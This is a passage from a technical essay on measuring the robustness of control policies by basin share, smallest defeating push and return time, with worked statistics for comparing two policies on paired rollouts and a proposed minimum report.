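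No deterministic policy without memory can exceed 25 percent in this test, because at every nonzero state the two kinds of wiring require opposite pushes. A higher score therefore shows that the policy identifies which machine it is controlling. In effect, the wiring is an extra state variable that stays constant during a run.

The objection is right about a single basin, but a share measured over a stated family of environments can answer part of it. The family has to include environments that need different actions. If they differed only by small changes in growth rate, a fixed rule could score well on all of them without learning anything. The choice of family also affects the score as much as the choice of test region does.

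### One number for many directions

Altair doubts that a single intuitive measure of robustness exists, because a system can be disturbed along so many dimensions. He considers calculating how quickly the optimization score changes with each state variable and combining these rates into one number. He is not satisfied with this, partly because units of position and momentum are not directly comparable.

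Altair illustrates an alternative with a glider gun, a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that keeps producing small moving patterns called gliders. He proposes flipping one cell at a time, running each altered grid for 1,000 generations and plotting how many gliders are lost. He had not run the experiment, but he expected most flips to cause either no loss or almost total failure. The plot would show how gracefully the gun fails, which a single average would hide.

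Continuous systems give good reasons to share his doubt. Krakovská and colleagues discuss the equation

dx/dt = x(x − 1/ε)(x + ε),

whose target at zero has a basin from −ε to 1/ε. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.1 widens the basin from 2 to 10.1 units but reduces the smallest push that prevents recovery from 1 to 0.1. The local stability test does not detect the change, because the eigenvalue at zero is −1 for every ε.

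The two measures can also differ on which pushes are most dangerous. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* examines a pendulum under a constant torque, which can hang still or rotate forever. Above a torque of about 0.15, the smallest push that starts it rotating is backward. But at every torque in the study, the pendulum recovers from random backward pushes more often than from random forward ones.

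The basin and the smallest defeating push together don't show whether a system will survive repeated disturbances. Krakovská and colleagues describe two model populations that each settle at 100,000 tonnes and die out below 20,000. They have the same basin, the same smallest defeating push and the same local recovery rate. If someone removes 24,000 tonnes every six months, the first population survives, but the second collapses because it recovers more slowly from large losses.

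Altair's doubt therefore seems justified. It is a reason not to rank policies by one universal number, but it doesn't rule out reporting a few different measurements side by side.

### Ranking two policies on the same system

The basin share can still rank two policies if they control the same system and are tested with the same state variables, test region, start distribution, target and horizon. The team should set all of these before looking at the results. It should also choose a region where both policies sometimes fail, since two scores of 100 percent give no ranking.

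As before, the comparison takes fewer rollouts if both policies run from the same N random starts. Suppose a team does this with 1,000 starts and gets the following counts:

| | B recovers | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A recovers | 450 | 60 |
| A fails | 30 | 460 |

A recovers from 51 percent of the starts and B from 48 percent. To find the standard error of the difference, give each start a score of 1 if only A recovers, −1 if only B recovers, and 0 if the policies agree. Write b for the number of starts from which only A recovers and c for the number from which only B does. The average score is the difference in basin share,

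D = (b − c)/N,

and its standard error is

√[((b + c)/N − D²)/N].

With b = 60 and c = 30, D is 3 percentage points and the standard error is √[(0.09 − 0.0009)/1,000], or 0.94 points. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.1 to 4.9 points, so A has the larger share.

When the policies disagree on only a few starts, an exact test is safer. If they had equal shares, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either policy, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur about 0.2 percent of the time. Three disagreements that all favour A would be weak evidence, since three tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time.

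### Nested basins and crossing basins

If policy A recovers from every start that policy B recovers from, B's basin lies inside A's. A's share is therefore at least as large as B's, whatever coordinates and distribution are used to measure both.

Halving the strength of the toy loop's motor shrinks its basin to the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which lies inside the original basin. The smaller and larger basins have shares of 25 and 50 percent when measured in x, and 1.6 and 12.5 percent when measured in x³. The original basin is larger in both coordinates, but it is twice the size of the smaller one in x and eight times its size in x³. Nesting therefore supports the claim that one basin is larger, but not a claim about how many times larger it is.

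No controller with the same motor can recover from a state outside the toy policy's basin, so the toy policy ranks first or ties for first under any measure.

If each policy recovers from a region where the other fails, the basins cross. Suppose the motor is strong enough for both of these versions of the toy policy:

| Policy | Basin | Share in x | Share in x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which pushes up to 1 in both directions | −1 to 1 | 50% | 12.5% |
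| B, which pushes down by up to 1.3 but up by only 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.3 | 47.5% | 15.1% |

A's basin is larger when measured in x, and B's is larger when measured in x³, so no calculation can settle which is larger in general. A is the better choice if the machine mostly starts between −1 and −0.6, and B is the better choice if it mostly starts between 1 and 1.3. The team has to decide from the task which starts matter, because the ranking depends on them.

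Paired rollouts can show which situation applies. In the example with 1,000 starts, each policy recovered from some starts where the other failed, so the basins cross unless those results come from numerical errors or a short horizon. If c were zero, the 3/N rule would limit the region where only B recovers to 0.3 percent of the start distribution, with 95 percent confidence. That would be good evidence, but not proof, that the basins are nearly nested. The totals that Xu and Tran published for their two cart-pole policies do not include c, so they do not show whether the better policy's basin contains the other's.

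If each policy succeeds from some starts where the other fails, the team should publish every start with both outcomes. Morr and colleagues draw their starts uniformly, then weight them by the chosen distribution. Readers can likewise weight the published starts by the disturbances they expect and see which policy does better. They cannot extend the result to starts outside the original test region.

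Two policies that control different systems have no starts in common, so none of this applies to them. If the basin covers 57 percent of starts for a pole on a cart and 50 percent for the toy loop, that does not mean the cart's policy is better or optimizes more strongly. Converting both shares into bits does not help, because the conversion adds more choices and the policies still have no starts in common.

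### A minimum report

Five measurements cover most of the differences described so far. The table gives them for the toy loop, with starts drawn uniformly from −2 to 2 and intervals for 10,000 rollouts.

| Measurement | Gain 2 | Gain 10 | Gain 2, motor half as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin share, with 95% interval | 50 ± 1.0% | 50 ± 1.0% | 25 ± 0.9% |
| Smallest defeating push | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
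| Largest constant push tolerated | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Median return time to within 0.01 of zero | 3.9 | 0.84 | 3.2 |
| Basin share with the motor off | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Morr and colleagues use one batch of rollouts to calculate the basin share, the median return time and the distance from the attractor to the nearest failed start. For each start, they record where the run ends up, how long it takes to get there and how far the start is from the attractor.

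That last distance is only an upper limit on the smallest defeating push. In the toy loop, 10,000 starts should bring it within about 0.0002 of the true value. In many dimensions it can be far too high. According to *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, the share of random pushes that cause failure just above the threshold grows as

(q − σ)^((n − 1)/2),

where q is the size of the push, σ is the threshold and n is the number of state variables. With 12 variables, reducing the excess q − σ by a factor of ten makes failures about 300,000 times rarer. The report should therefore use a guided search instead.

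The lasting push needs its own runs, and for a machine the report should list the directions and frequencies the team tried.

Return time needs a precise definition, because different definitions can rank systems in opposite orders. Krakovská and colleagues cite simulations of two lake food webs, one dominated by fish that eat plankton and the other by fish that eat other fish. The first looked more resilient when judged by its local recovery rate, but the second looked more resilient when the measure covered the whole recovery. The median return time over rollouts also covers the whole recovery, and unlike the maximum, it stays finite when some starts lie very close to the basin's edge.

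The median return time can also fall because the basin has shrunk. Halving the motor's strength lowers it from 3.9 to 3.2, because the slowest starts no longer recover and so are left out of the calculation. Morr and colleagues saw a similar effect in a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation. As the basin of the present circulation shrank towards zero, its median return time first rose, then fell steeply just before the circulation collapsed. They suggest that the shrinking basin had lost its slowest starts. The return time should therefore always appear next to the basin share.

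The team can rerun the same starts with the motor off to see how many recover without the policy. If almost none do, as in the toy loop, a simple hand-written controller is a more demanding comparison. A trained network that recovers from 60 percent of starts is less impressive if a standard linear controller recovers from 59 percent.

These five measurements are a minimum, and they can still be misleading. In the table, gain 10 does at least as well as gain 2 in every row, but it tolerates only a quarter as much delay. If the machine's delay, mass or motor strength may change, the report needs another row for each, giving the range over which the policy still recovers.
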